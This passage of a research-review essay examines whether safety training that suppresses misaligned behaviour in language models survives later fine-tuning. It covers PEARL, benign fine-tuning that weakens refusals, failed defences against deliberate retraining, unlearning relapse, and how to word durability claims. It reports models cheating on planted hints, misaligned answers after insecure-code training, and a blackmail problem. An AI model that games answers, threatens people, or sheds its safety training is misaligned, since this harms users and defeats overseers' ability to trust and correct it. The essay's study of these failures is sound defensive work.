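3. During reinforcement learning, they present each prompt once on its own and twice with the opening of a stored bad response already in place. They cut the opening off at a random point, up to 256 tokens in for the cheating model and up to 40 for the insecure-code model.
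4. The model writes four or eight continuations from each of these three starting points. The scoring covers only the new text. As before, the cheating model earns +1 for the true answer and −1 for the planted one. For the insecure-code model, a grader rates how well the continuation accords with human values, on a scale that runs from −1 to 1.
5. The researchers convert each score *r* into an advantage, (*r* − *μ*)/*σ*, where *μ* and *σ* are the average and standard deviation of the scores from the same starting point. Training makes continuations with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It never trains the model to produce the borrowed opening.

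Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model only on responses it writes from the beginning. Once the model has partly improved, nearly all of those start well, so it gets little practice at recovering from a bad start, which PEARL provides. Comparing scores only between responses that share a starting point stops the clean prompts, which the model already handles well, from dominating the training.

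### How long the suppression lasted

The table shows the results for GPT-OSS-20B. The cheating rate was 70.3% before treatment, and the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time. "Recovery examples" is a supervised version of PEARL, in which the model learns from written examples that begin badly and then correct themselves.

| Treatment | Cheating after treatment | After 6,000 unrelated examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | Misalignment after treatment | After 18,000 insecure-code examples |
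|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% | 3.83% | 14.82% |
| Recovery examples | 8.4% | – | 35.4% | 1.56% | 12.54% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% | 3.15% | 6.28% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% | 1.02% | 1.67% |

PEARL also had the best results on ability. After PEARL, the cheating model answered 58.7% of ordinary questions correctly, against 57.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 57.5% for the original GPT-OSS-20B. With a misleading hint in the prompt, it still answered 55.4% correctly, compared with 43.0% for the original model.

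The unrelated examples are the most relevant to a developer's ordinary work, but PEARL's advantage on them is less clear than it looks. The cheating rate roughly doubled for all three treatments, and PEARL finished lowest largely because it started lowest. The counts are also small, because the test had 200 questions and included only those that the model answered correctly without a hint. PEARL went from about two questions per run to about five, and supervised fine-tuning from about seven to twelve. The researchers averaged three runs with different random seeds (numbers that determine chance events in training, such as the order of the examples), which helps, but the precise ratios still don't mean much.

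In the insecure-code model, by contrast, further training on the unrelated examples did not bring the misalignment back. The rate fell from 3.62% to 0.88% after treatment with supervised fine-tuning, and rose from zero to 0.12%, or about one answer in 800, after treatment with PEARL. A tester who tried only benign data would have concluded that both treatments were durable. Training on the original bad data showed a clear difference between them, although the "18,000 examples" were the same 6,000 shown to the model three times.

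The row for recovery examples shows why a low score straight after treatment does not reliably predict whether the suppression will last. On the insecure-code model, this treatment started at half the rate of ordinary reinforcement learning and finished at twice the rate. The researchers found the same reversal on 48 further prompts not used in training or the main test. On those prompts, recovery examples had the lowest initial rate of any treatment, 1.2%, and the highest final rate, 12.5%. PEARL went from 1.6% to 2.0%.

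PEARL's reward on this model came from the same grader that measured the results, so the model might have learned only to score well with that grader. To check this, the researchers had three other models grade the answers, and none put PEARL's misalignment above 1.4% at any stage.

The gap between PEARL and ordinary reinforcement learning is smaller in a fairer comparison. PEARL uses up to three times as many responses per prompt. With the same number of responses and no warm-up, ordinary reinforcement learning ended at 1.50% after the 18,000 examples and PEARL at 0.12%. PEARL still did better, but much of the difference in the table seems to come from the warm-up and extra responses.

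In one case, suppression from plain supervised fine-tuning lasted longer than suppression from PEARL. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, both treated versions of the cheating model cheated about 7.5% of the time after further training on 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000 the supervised version cheated much less than the PEARL version. He et al. suggest that supervised fine-tuning works well here because its data directly target the hints. Its cheating rate also rose less after training on the unrelated examples, from 3.9% to 4.5%, compared with a rise from 1.6% to 4.0% for PEARL. PEARL's final rate was still slightly lower, so a developer should report both the rise and the final rate, since the choice of measure determines which treatment appears more durable.

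Further training can even improve a model after a failed treatment. Reinforcement learning left Qwen3-4B cheating 74.8% of the time and much worse at ordinary questions. After training on the 6,000 unrelated examples, it cheated 5.2% of the time and its accuracy doubled to 50.8%.

### Benign fine-tuning of released models

Most other evidence is about whether released models still refuse harmful requests after further training. This evidence is less direct, because a model that starts to answer harmful requests has not necessarily regained another behaviour, such as blackmail. But it covers more models and more kinds of data.

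Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open-weight models on two general question-and-answer datasets, after removing anything related to safety. They trained each combination five times with different seeds and tested the results on 440 unsafe requests. Every combination complied with substantially more of them than the original model did. The increase occurred under every seed, but its size varied. In the most extreme case, a Llama model complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another.

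If a developer compared two treatments by training one model with each, a nine-point difference between seeds could make the worse treatment look better. Even repeated tests of a single fine-tuned model varied noticeably.

Fraser and colleagues also found two cases in which safety improved. In one, they had the Llama model answer the questions in the two collections and then trained it on its own answers. After a single pass through one of the collections, it complied with fewer unsafe requests than the original model, but after more passes it ended slightly worse. Both collections did far less damage with the model's own answers than with the original answers. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from unfamiliar content or style rather than from fine-tuning itself.

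The other case was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which became safer when the researchers fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service. They suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during or after such training. If so, we can learn little from the result about how durable the model's original safety training was, but it shows that a company that controls later training can prevent some of the damage.

Whether suppression survives further training can depend on the model and the training method. Springer and colleagues rated harmfulness from 1 to 5 before and after training on several small data sets. Training with LoRA on 100 school mathematics problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 1.24 to 3.63, while Llama-3.2-3B's stayed at about 1.1. They write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama's score was effectively unchanged in two of their LoRA runs, falling by 0.01. After training on 100 instructions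 that earlier work had identified as risky, the same Llama model scored 1.18 with LoRA and 3.70 when training could change all its weights.

So benign fine-tuning often weakens safety, but a developer cannot assume that it will do so in a particular model, or that a harmless result with one method will hold for another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the result can also depend on the choice of test prompts, which makes the general literature an even weaker substitute for testing the model in question.

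### Defences against deliberate retraining

Anyone who has a model's weights can also try to remove its safety training. Researchers have designed defences against this, but the record of those defences is a reason to be cautious about claims of durability.

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six defences on four open-weight models by continuing harmful training for longer than usual. In all 72 runs on defended models, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate (which sets how much each training step changes the weights), all six defended models had final harmfulness scores within 0.013 of the undefended model's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

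The defences failed to different extents. One kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout on the model Zephyr, but that model had lost much of its ability before the harmful training began. In some other runs, harmfulness rose only as the model became less capable, which would make it less useful to an attacker. Each run used a single seed, so small differences between defences are unreliable, but a rise in all 72 runs is unlikely to be due to chance.

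Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, show that a defence can resist a small amount of harmful training and still fail against more. They tuned one defence to resist a weakened version of the training, and on Qwen3-8B it cut the resulting harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version, every defence tuned this way ended at 0.82 or higher. They also cite a review which found that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while the best result from independent testers is several hundred.

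Small changes in procedure have also overturned published results. Zloczower and colleagues describe an earlier study of two defences in which a different seed, training program or data set was enough to change the conclusion.

### Designing a durability test

A tester can use these results to design a test for a treated model. The test prompts, grader and threshold should stay the same as at baseline, since a change in any of them could look like a relapse. The tester can also copy the model and give each copy different further training, which an oncologist can't do with a patient.

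The most informative test uses the training the model will undergo next, such as a developer's planned round of reinforcement learning. If customers will fine-tune the model, the tester should try both LoRA and full fine-tuning on several kinds of benign data, including some written in a style unlike the model's own. It also helps to check how many of the harmless training prompts the treated model would refuse, because Wang and colleagues' work suggests that learning to answer those is a particular risk.

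When the original bad data exist, a useful severe test is to retrain a copy of the model on them and never release that copy. Anthropic's blackmail problem has no such small data set, because the behaviour seems to have come from the first stage of training. He et al. used only supervised fine-tuning for their later training, and Anthropic's own check of persistence used reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Neither shows whether the suppression survives reinforcement learning for an unrelated purpose, so that deserves a separate run.

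The longest run should exceed the most training the developer expects the model to receive. Testing at 0, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 examples would catch an early relapse without requiring hundreds of tests. Zloczower and colleagues saved 21 versions of each model at roughly this spacing.

If short runs are likely in practice, the tester should include some, because early results from a long run don't quite show what a short run would do. The learning rate usually starts low, rises, and then falls again towards the end of a run. The tester should also vary the learning rate itself. When He and colleagues raised it to five times the original setting, all the treatments of the cheating model degraded badly after 2,000 cheating examples.

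Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings for each model and type of training, then reported the most harmful result among those in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of ability. The limit matters because training can make a model look harmful while making it nearly useless. Without it, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 59% to 18% in one case. A developer could reasonably report both the typical result and the worst one, but should not present the worst result as what an ordinary customer will see.

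Fraser and colleagues used five seeds, and He and colleagues used three for their main results. Either number is enough to reveal large variation, but not to rule out an occasional relapse. The calculation is the same as for clean answers, but counts training runs instead. If every run stays clean, the highest relapse rate still compatible with the result is 63% for three runs and 45% for five. Ruling out a relapse rate above 10% would take 29 clean runs. That is practical for a small model under LoRA but probably not for a large one, so many developers will have to state a weaker bound.

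To support a claim about one released model, the tester can start every run from that model and vary only the random seed for the later training. A claim that the *treatment* is durable also requires repeating the treatment with different seeds, because the suppression may not survive further training equally well in each resulting model.

A durability curve plots the rate of the behaviour against the amount of later training. It should show a separate line for each seed, because an average can hide one relapse among five runs. A second curve below it, for general ability, shows whether the rate is low because the model is damaged. The plot also needs the rate before treatment and a relearning control, which is a model that never had the behaviour and receives the same later training.

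Two rules from oncology help in reading the curve. The first is to measure a rise from the lowest rate the model has reached, just as RECIST measures progression from the smallest tumour sum so far and not from the baseline. If the insecure-code model's rate rose from 0.88% back to 3.62%, that would count as worsening even though it only matches the rate straight after treatment. The second is that the rise should exceed the noise. With 800 independent answers and a true rate of 1%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 0.35 percentage points, and a curve with many points will show some small rises by chance. A tester can check a suspicious rise with little extra work by testing a fresh sample at the same point.

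The other rule concerns patients who are still in remission when a study ends. Statisticians call their results censored, meaning that the patients count as free of relapse up to their last examination and nothing is assumed about what happened later. A training run in which the behaviour never returns should be reported the same way, for example as "no relapse within 16,000 examples". Calling the suppression "durable" without giving the number of examples leaves out the most important information.

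### Why a fixed amount of training cannot show permanence

A flat curve may start to rise just after the test stops. This happened in one of He and colleagues' comparisons, in which they treated the insecure-code model with ordinary reinforcement learning, using eight responses per prompt and no warm-up. They then retrained it on insecure code:

| Insecure-code examples | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
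| 0 | 0.25% |
| 2,000 | 0.38% |
| 6,000 | 0.12% |
| 12,000 | 1.82% |
| 18,000 | 3.22% |

A tester who stopped at 6,000 examples would have seen no relapse, and even a slight improvement. The curve is at least consistent with Springer and colleagues' theory. If damage grows with the fourth power of the number of training steps, a rise of 0.1 percentage points after 1,000 steps would be too small to notice, but after 4,000 steps it would be 256 times as large, or 25.6 points. The rule holds only early in training, so real curves won't follow it for long, but the example shows that a short flat stretch is weak evidence that the suppression will last.

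A longer test still can't show whether the suppression would survive more training than the test included. Zloczower and colleagues point out that their own test, three passes through 9,000 examples, was also limited, so they can't tell whether the defence that held on Zephyr would survive more. The content of the training can vary as well as the amount. A model might stay free of the harmful behaviour through a million mathematics problems and still relapse after a few hundred examples of something else.

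Oncologists can set a sensible length of follow-up because they have watched many earlier patients with the same cancer. Developers have no such record for treated models. The number of further training examples also does not measure the risk of relapse as years since treatment can, because the risk depends partly on which examples are used.

This limit matters more if a company publishes the model's weights. A company that keeps them private controls any later training and can repeat the test after each round, so the suppression needs to last only until the next test. Once the weights are published, anyone can train the model for as long as they like on any data, and the company can claim durability only for the kinds and amounts of training it tried.

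## Telling a relapse from a missed remainder and from new learning

Suppose a model passes its tests after safety training, a customer fine-tunes it, and it then threatens to expose somebody's secrets. The model might have made the same threat before the fine-tuning if anyone had tried that prompt, in which case the developer needs a better test. If the customer's data taught the model to make threats, the safety training may have worked.

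### Four explanations

A behaviour can reappear because safety training never suppressed it in that setting, because later training reactivated a remainder, or because later training taught it afresh. The model may also have reverted to tendencies from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Comparing the model with an earlier copy and with a relearning control should give different results under these different explanations.

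| Explanation | Copy saved before the later training, same prompt | Control that never had the behaviour, same later training | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never suppressed in that setting | Misbehaves | Behaves well | The later training makes little difference |
| Remainder reactivated | Behaves well | Behaves well, or needs much more training to misbehave | Details return that the later data did not contain |
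| Taught afresh | Behaves well | Misbehaves after about as much training | The later data contain something that could teach the behaviour |
| Fallback on pretraining | Behaves well | Behaves well only if its pretraining lacked the tendency | The rate moves towards the pretrained model's rate and levels off |

Running the prompt on the saved copy should come first because it takes almost no effort. If the copy misbehaves just as often, the earlier tests missed the behaviour and this is not a relapse. The other three explanations are harder to tell apart, and more than one can be true.

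The idea of a fallback comes from *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), which calls the effect elasticity. In its experiments, training a model back towards an earlier stage was easier than training it forward to the next one, for every model and data set tried. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises the proposed explanation, which is that pretraining has a stronger influence on behaviour because it uses vastly more data than safety training. It adds that some training examples cause more of a return to pretrained behaviour than others, especially those furthest from what the model would have predicted. The elasticity experiments fit this explanation, but leftover traces of the earlier stage would also make it easier to go back.

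The rate of the behaviour in the pretrained or untreated model can help identify the cause of a later rise. He et al. found that their model followed planted hints 26.1% of the time before they taught it to cheat. No treated version exceeded 12.4% after training on the unrelated examples, so a partial return to the original rate could explain the whole rise. A rate well above 26.1% would need another explanation.

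If Anthropic's blackmail problem came largely from pretraining, there is almost no difference between a remainder and a fallback, because the remainder is the pretrained tendency.

### Recurrence or a second cancer

Oncologists face a similar question when a patient who has had cancer develops another tumour. It may have grown from surviving cells, or it may be a second primary tumour, a new cancer that arose independently. The answer affects treatment. *Clonality analysis of pulmonary tumors by genome-wide copy number profiling* explains that doctors who decide that several lung tumours are one cancer that has spread usually give drugs that treat the whole body, without expecting a cure.

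*Triple synchronous primary lung cancer*, a case report, sets out Martini and Melamed's traditional rules for lung cancer. A later tumour counts as a new primary if it looks different from the first under the microscope. If it looks the same, it counts only if it appears after at least two tumour-free years, in a different lobe, with no sign of spread outside the lungs.

These rules are sensible, but each clue can mislead. *Genomic classification of intrapulmonary metastasis and multiple primary lung cancer* (Won, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient with two tumours eight years apart, first diagnosed as separate cancers. The tumours shared eight mutations and had only two and three of their own, so the second had almost certainly spread from the first. Another patient had two tumours that looked alike and had been diagnosed as one cancer. They shared nine mutations but had 118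 and 596 of their own, and further analysis supported two separate cancers. The genetic method gave a different answer from the original diagnosis in four of twelve uncertain cases.

A rare mutation shared by two tumours is much better evidence that they are related than a common one, because two unrelated tumours of the same type may both have the common mutation by coincidence. Lips, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Genomic analysis defines clonal relationships of ductal carcinoma in situ*, used a method that gives rare mutations more weight. They studied 95 women treated for an early, non-invasive breast cancer who later developed invasive cancer in the same breast. The new cancer was related to the old one in 75% of cases, unrelated in 18% and ambiguous in 7%, though doctors commonly call all such cases recurrences.

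A coarse test can also make a true recurrence look like a new cancer, because it can miss mutations that the two tumours share. In *Phylogenetic analysis of paired breast carcinomas identifies genetic events* (2025), the researchers classified 7% of recurrences as new tumours when they sequenced all the protein-coding DNA, but 29% when they used coarser methods.

For a model, the form of the behaviour corresponds to tissue type, and the setting in which it appears corresponds to site. Form is a weak clue, because Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, found that models with similar scores for harmful answers could differ internally and in how easily they could be repaired. The interval has to be measured by the amount and kind of training, since the number of days elapsed is uninformative.

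The closest equivalent to a rare shared mutation is an arbitrary detail that the later training could not have taught. Researchers who build a model organism could plant one on purpose, for example by training the model to sign its threats with an invented name. If the threats return with the same signature after fine-tuning on data that don't contain the name, part of the original behaviour must have survived. A behaviour that arose by accident may have no such detail, and flattery or a generic threat could easily arise twice, as a common mutation can.

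### Comparing how fast models relearn

Without a reliable baseline, it is hard to say whether a behaviour that returns after 400 training examples has returned quickly. Deeb and Roger (2024) make this point about unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget particular information, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* A relearning control provides the baseline.

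Research on image models shows how much the conclusion can depend on the control. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) describes experiments in which Siddiqui and colleagues trained image classifiers to forget certain pictures and then trained them further on other pictures only. Most of the classifiers recovered what they had supposedly forgotten. The control, a model retrained without those pictures, did not, which is good evidence that the recovery came from a remainder.

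In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), by contrast, the control also recovered. The control was a classifier retrained without one class of picture, and it started with 0% accuracy on that class. Its accuracy typically rose to about 66% under one relearning test and about 12% under another. A tester with only an unlearned model and the first test might have taken a similar rise as proof that the class was still there.

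The result can also depend on the data. *UNO* (2025) gave image generators a short round of relearning. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model recovered less than the retrained control, but on photographs of faces they all recovered more.

A network with random weights is a convenient control but usually too weak, because it lacks every ability, not only the one in question. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), such a network failed to reach the recovery threshold within 1,000 training updates, so almost any trained language model would look fast by comparison.

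Even so, the random-weights comparison is informative in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), which repeated it at many points during fine-tuning. The researchers trained a network on sequences from a formal grammar, fine-tuned it until it stopped using some of the rules, and then retrained it on the original grammar. For most levels of the grammar, the network relearned the suppressed rules much faster than a new network learned them, but this advantage disappeared after much longer fine-tuning. At the lowest level, however, a new network learned the rules within a few steps, and the fine-tuned network took longer because training first had to undo the suppression. Slow relearning may therefore reflect strong suppression and does not prove that nothing remains.

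The cheating experiment by He and colleagues includes a rough control of this kind. Training on the original 2,000 cheating examples had raised the cheating rate to 70.3%, but training the treated versions on the same number raised it only to about 22% to 36%. If the settings were comparable, the treated models learned to cheat more slowly than a model that had never been taught to, so their return to cheating is not evidence of a remainder, although it doesn't rule one out.

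**All the figures in this example of a fuller comparison are invented.** A developer has trained a model organism to stop falsifying records, but the behaviour reappears after some harmless fine-tuning. The developer makes two controls from the version from before the model learned to falsify records, and gives one of them the same safety training as the treated model. The developer then runs two tests on every model, training it on either 2,000 harmless examples or as many bad examples as it takes to reach a falsification rate of 20%. The developer repeats the second test five times for each model.

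| Model | Rate after 2,000 harmless examples | Bad examples needed to reach 20% (average) | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated model | 12% | 400 | 300–500 |
| Control | 1% | 1,600 | 1,300–1,900 |
| Control with the same safety training | 1% | 2,000 | 1,700–2,300 |

The fairest comparison is between the top and bottom rows, because safety training may itself change how fast a model learns. The treated model needed 80% fewer bad examples than the control in that comparison (400 rather than 2,000), and all five of its runs were faster than all five of the control's. If the two models learned equally fast, the chance of all five treated runs being the fastest would be 1 in 252, because there are 252 ways to choose five runs out of ten.

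The harmless examples did not teach the behaviour to either control, so new learning is a poor explanation for the 12%. A fallback on pretraining is also unlikely, because all three models share the same pretraining and only one changed. That leaves a reactivated remainder as the explanation. If the treated model had stayed at 1% after the harmless data and needed 1,900 bad examples to show the behaviour again, new learning would have been the better explanation.

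This comparison is practical when a behaviour came from a known round of fine-tuning, because the developer can go back to the version from before that round. It is much harder when the behaviour came from pretraining, because a proper control would need a new pretraining run without whatever caused the behaviour, and the developer may not know what that was.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

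Deeb and Roger's test avoids part of this problem by checking whether a model recovers facts it has not been retaught. They used sets of facts that were independent of one another, so that knowing some would not help a model guess the rest. After applying unlearning to all the facts, they retrained the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. If the model could answer questions about that fifth, the information had probably stayed in its weights.

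The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. To measure how much knowledge returned, they divided the unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, such as the years of historical events, the ratio was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods, so the methods had mostly hidden the information rather than removed it.

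The results were different for invented birthdays, which the researchers had first taught the model through fine-tuning. Two of the three methods had ratios below 35%. Guessing on four-choice questions gives about 25% accuracy, so a ratio this low may mean that the model recovered little or nothing. A control model that had not first been taught the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, which confirms that the birthdays used in retraining revealed little about the ones tested.

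They also checked that the test could find information they knew was there. They taught the birthdays to the first half of a model's layers, then did the unlearning only in the second half. Accuracy on the birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought it back to 83% on the others. A negative result is still weaker evidence than a positive one, because each fact could be hidden separately, and retraining on some would then not reveal the rest.

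The contrast between the two kinds of facts suggests that a treatment that works on a model organism may well do less against a behaviour from pretraining. Researchers usually create model organisms through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger suspect that what a model learns that way may be superficial and easier to reverse. However, they tested only one data set of facts taught by fine-tuning.

Later researchers have used the test to compare unlearning methods, for example in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026). Others have studied which harmless data bring forgotten material back. In *BLUR* (2025), every kind of text the researchers tried, even text with little relevance, made the unlearned models' answers more like the original ones. Closely related text had a larger effect, and meaningless filler text had a marginal one. *Rethinking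 Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that format matters more than topic. Text in the same format about different people or things restored the forgotten answers, but text about the same people or things in a different format did not.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Training on one text changes the probabilities of others, so training on a related text can make the forgotten answers more likely even if it contains none of them. The theory covers knowledge that a model gained in fine-tuning, not in pretraining. The practical lesson for testers is to include some harmless data in the same format as the original bad data.

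Deeb and Roger's test is harder to apply to a behaviour, because instances of misbehaviour are not independent as birthdays are. A tester might retrain a model on falsified invoices and see whether blackmail returns. But the invoice training could itself cause blackmail through emergent misalignment, so its return would show a remainder only if a relearning control did not start blackmailing people after the same training.

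### Removal that goes deeper

The unlearning results could suggest that nothing is ever really removed. Two lines of research suggest otherwise, at least for some things.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) kept dangerous knowledge out of models by filtering text on biological threats from the pretraining data and training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the documents, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times as much training as models with safeguards added later could resist. Ordinary training on Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that tries to scramble how a finished model processes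 harmful material.

This is closer to preventing a cancer than to treating one. A developer can't apply it to a finished model without starting again. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when the prompt supplied it, and none of the defences withstood retraining combined with such prompts.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge but not for propensities, such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Another group's models, trained on data with harmful content filtered out, did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. Blackmail takes little special knowledge, so it is mostly a propensity, and filtering may not do much to prevent it.

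Pruning sets chosen weights to zero and can be applied to a finished model. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each weight contributed to harmful answers and pruned those that mattered for harm but not for ordinary tasks. They pruned about one weight in 100,000 to 200,000, then fine-tuned the pruned and unpruned models on harmless instructions and scored their answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1.

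| Model after harmless fine-tuning | Unpruned | Pruned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.300 | 0.036 | −88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.204 | 0.083 | −59% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.224 | 0.153 | −32% |

Pruning worked very well on Llama but gave the largest Qwen model only modest protection. It also raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions about financial advice from 2% to 70%. When Orgad and colleagues trained the pruned models on just 30 harmful examples, much of the harmful behaviour returned, though the answers were often less useful to a malicious person. They conclude that pruning disrupted how the models produce harmful answers but left the underlying knowledge in place.

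A tester could use their method like a genetic test for relapse, to check whether the returned behaviour depends on the same weights as the original. But shared weights, like common mutations, can arise without shared descent. When they looked at emergent misalignment from bad medical advice, extreme sports and risky financial advice, the important weights overlapped across all three, although each model had learned its misbehaviour separately. To interpret an overlap, a tester would need to know how much to expect in a relearning control.

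### Where oncology stops fitting

Unlike a cancer, a behaviour needs a new input or new training to return. If it appears a year after release in an unchanged model, it helps to ask what was different about the prompt or the tools, not how long the remission lasted.

Someone unconnected with the original treatment may also bring the behaviour back. A customer may fine-tune the model, or a stranger may retrain a published copy. O'Brien and colleagues note that nobody can recall all the existing copies once the weights are public. One copy can relapse while the developer's copy stays in remission, so "the model has relapsed" is ambiguous unless the speaker names the version and who trained it.

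Oncologists have to infer a tumour's origin from the traces it carries, but testers can often investigate the origin of a returning behaviour by experiment. They can copy the model, make the copy relapse on purpose and then delete it. They can sometimes also build a control with the same history apart from the behaviour, which a doctor can't do for a patient.

The deepest difference is in the starting point. Cancer is a departure from healthy tissue, so treatment tries to restore an earlier state, but a model's untreated default may be the harmful behaviour. When Orgad and colleagues began the response to each harmful request with the opening of a compliant answer, the purely pretrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.66 for harmfulness, slightly above the 0.58 of the version with safety training. The pretrained model had no healthy earlier state to restore. Safety training has to add a disposition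 that pretraining did not supply, and a "relapse" may mean only that this disposition has weakened.

### Extinction as a rival comparison

Extinction, as psychologists use the term, may be a better comparison. In a typical experiment, a rat learns to fear a tone because a shock follows it. The experimenter then plays the tone without the shock until the fear fades. The psychologist Mark Bouton argues that this does not erase the original learning. In his view, the rat learns something new about the tone, and this second lesson depends more than the first on the context where it was learned.

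This theory helps explain why fear returns in several situations. In *renewal*, it returns when the rat hears the tone somewhere other than where extinction happened. Conditional misalignment is a close counterpart in models. Renewal describes it better than cancer does, because the behaviour can reappear without anything having to grow or hide in a particular place.

In *rapid reacquisition*, the experimenter pairs the tone with the shock again, and the fear returns faster than the rat first learned it. This is a good match for the suppressed grammar rules that a network relearned quickly. Psychologists have also found cases where reacquisition is slower than the first learning, much as with the lowest level of the grammar, so the speed of relearning needs careful interpretation in both fields.

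In *reinstatement*, a few shocks without the tone bring back a rat's fear of the tone. The nearest counterpart in language models is the return of forgotten facts after training on other material. The match is loose, because the rat had learned to expect a shock after the tone, while the harmless text that revives a forgotten answer may share little with it except format.

*Spontaneous recovery* is the return of fear after time has passed, and it has no counterpart in a model with fixed weights. Bouton treats the passage of time as another change of context. A later date in the prompt could bring a model's behaviour back, but that would be a new input, which a tester can try on the day the treatment ends.

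Extinction is also an imperfect comparison. The experimenter only stops the shocks, whereas safety training usually teaches a different response, which is closer to what psychologists call counterconditioning. The original learning also doesn't always survive in a network, since long enough fine-tuning eliminated the network's advantage in relearning most of the grammar. Still, renewal and rapid reacquisition are more useful than tumour growth for deciding what to test, because they suggest changing the context and measuring relearning against a control.

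## Wording the claim

After testing a treated model, a developer has to describe the result, and most people will read only that description. Oncologists say "no evidence of disease" to report only what certain tests found on a certain day, so the statement stays true even if the cancer comes back a year later.

A clinician writing on ASCO Connection, a site of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, describes using the phrase with men who have finished radiation therapy for prostate cancer. About half of them ask whether they are cured. The clinician tells them that there is no evidence of disease at present, because a blood test suggests that the cancer is not active. Each man also gets a copy of a letter to his primary care provider, which sets out how often to repeat the test and what result should send him back. City of Hope, an American cancer centre, quotes its oncologist Maurie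 Markman as advising that a doctor who tells a patient there is no evidence of disease should also promise further monitoring.

### Why many oncologists avoid "cured"

One reason is that the definitions conflict. According to MDedge's *'Cure' in Cancer*, the National Cancer Institute says a cured cancer will never come back, while the American Society of Clinical Oncology follows the five-year convention. A patient who relapses after eight years was cured only under the five-year convention. Evan Hall, an oncologist quoted in the article, had recently seen a melanoma return 30 years after diagnosis.

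Oncologists also worry that patients will hear "cured" as a promise. In *Use of the word "cure" in oncology*, Miller, Abraham and colleagues (2013) surveyed clinicians at an American cancer institute, and 117 of the 180 invited replied. Of those, 81% were hesitant to tell a patient that they were cured, and 63% said they never would. *Curability of metastatic cancer* found a gap between what oncologists believe and what they tell patients. Of 126 respondents, 82% thought that cancer which has spread through the body can be cured, but only 29% would tell some treated patients that they *had been* cured, while 74% would say that they *may have been* cured.

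This caution can keep patients from feeling cured even when they probably are. *Just Say Cure* (George, 2025) cites a survey of patients with stage I kidney cancer. Typically, 90% to 95% of such patients are free of cancer five years after surgery, but only 36% of those surveyed felt cured, and only 36% said that their doctor had told them they were. George tells patients in remission, "You are cured, until proven otherwise." That may be good for a patient, who gains some peace of mind and keeps going for scans. But similar wording would be unsuitable for a safety claim, because a customer who believes that a model is cured may give it more access and watch it less.

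Some evidence suggests that patients understand the gentler terms differently from professionals. *Communicating Information Regarding IBD Remission to Patients*, a survey of Americans with inflammatory bowel disease, cites earlier research in which patients took "remission" to mean an absence of symptoms, while professionals defined it by test results. About half the patients in the survey thought that remission would mean taking no medication. For "no evidence of disease" (NED), the evidence is weaker. One patient complained in a reply to the ASCO Connection post that when doctors say "NED", patients hear "cure".

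The choice of word can also change what people are willing to do. Researchers asked 454 people with HIV whether they would take a hypothetical drug that caused flu-like symptoms. If the symptoms lasted two weeks, 90% would take the drug for a "cure" and 69% for "clinical remission", according to aidsmap's *People with HIV more willing to consider a medication offering a 'cure'*. Relias Media's *Patients with HIV More Likely to Take Medication Described as ‘Cure’* reports that the researchers could not tell what respondents thought "cure" meant.

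### The Mississippi child

The best-known claim of a cure that had to be withdrawn concerned a baby in Mississippi with HIV. The baby, whose mother had HIV and had received no prenatal care, began antiretroviral drugs 30 hours after birth, and repeated tests confirmed the infection. Treatment stopped when the child was about 18 months old, during a period of missed clinic visits. At 23 months, standard tests found no virus.

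In March 2013, the University of Mississippi Medical Center issued a press release, *Researchers describe first 'functional HIV cure' in an infant*, about a child who was then about two and a half. The International AIDS Society defined a functional cure as lifelong control of the virus without drugs, even if some virus remains. *The ethics of talking about 'HIV cure'* (Rennie, Siedner and colleagues, 2015) points out that on this definition nobody can confirm a functional cure until the end of the patient's life.

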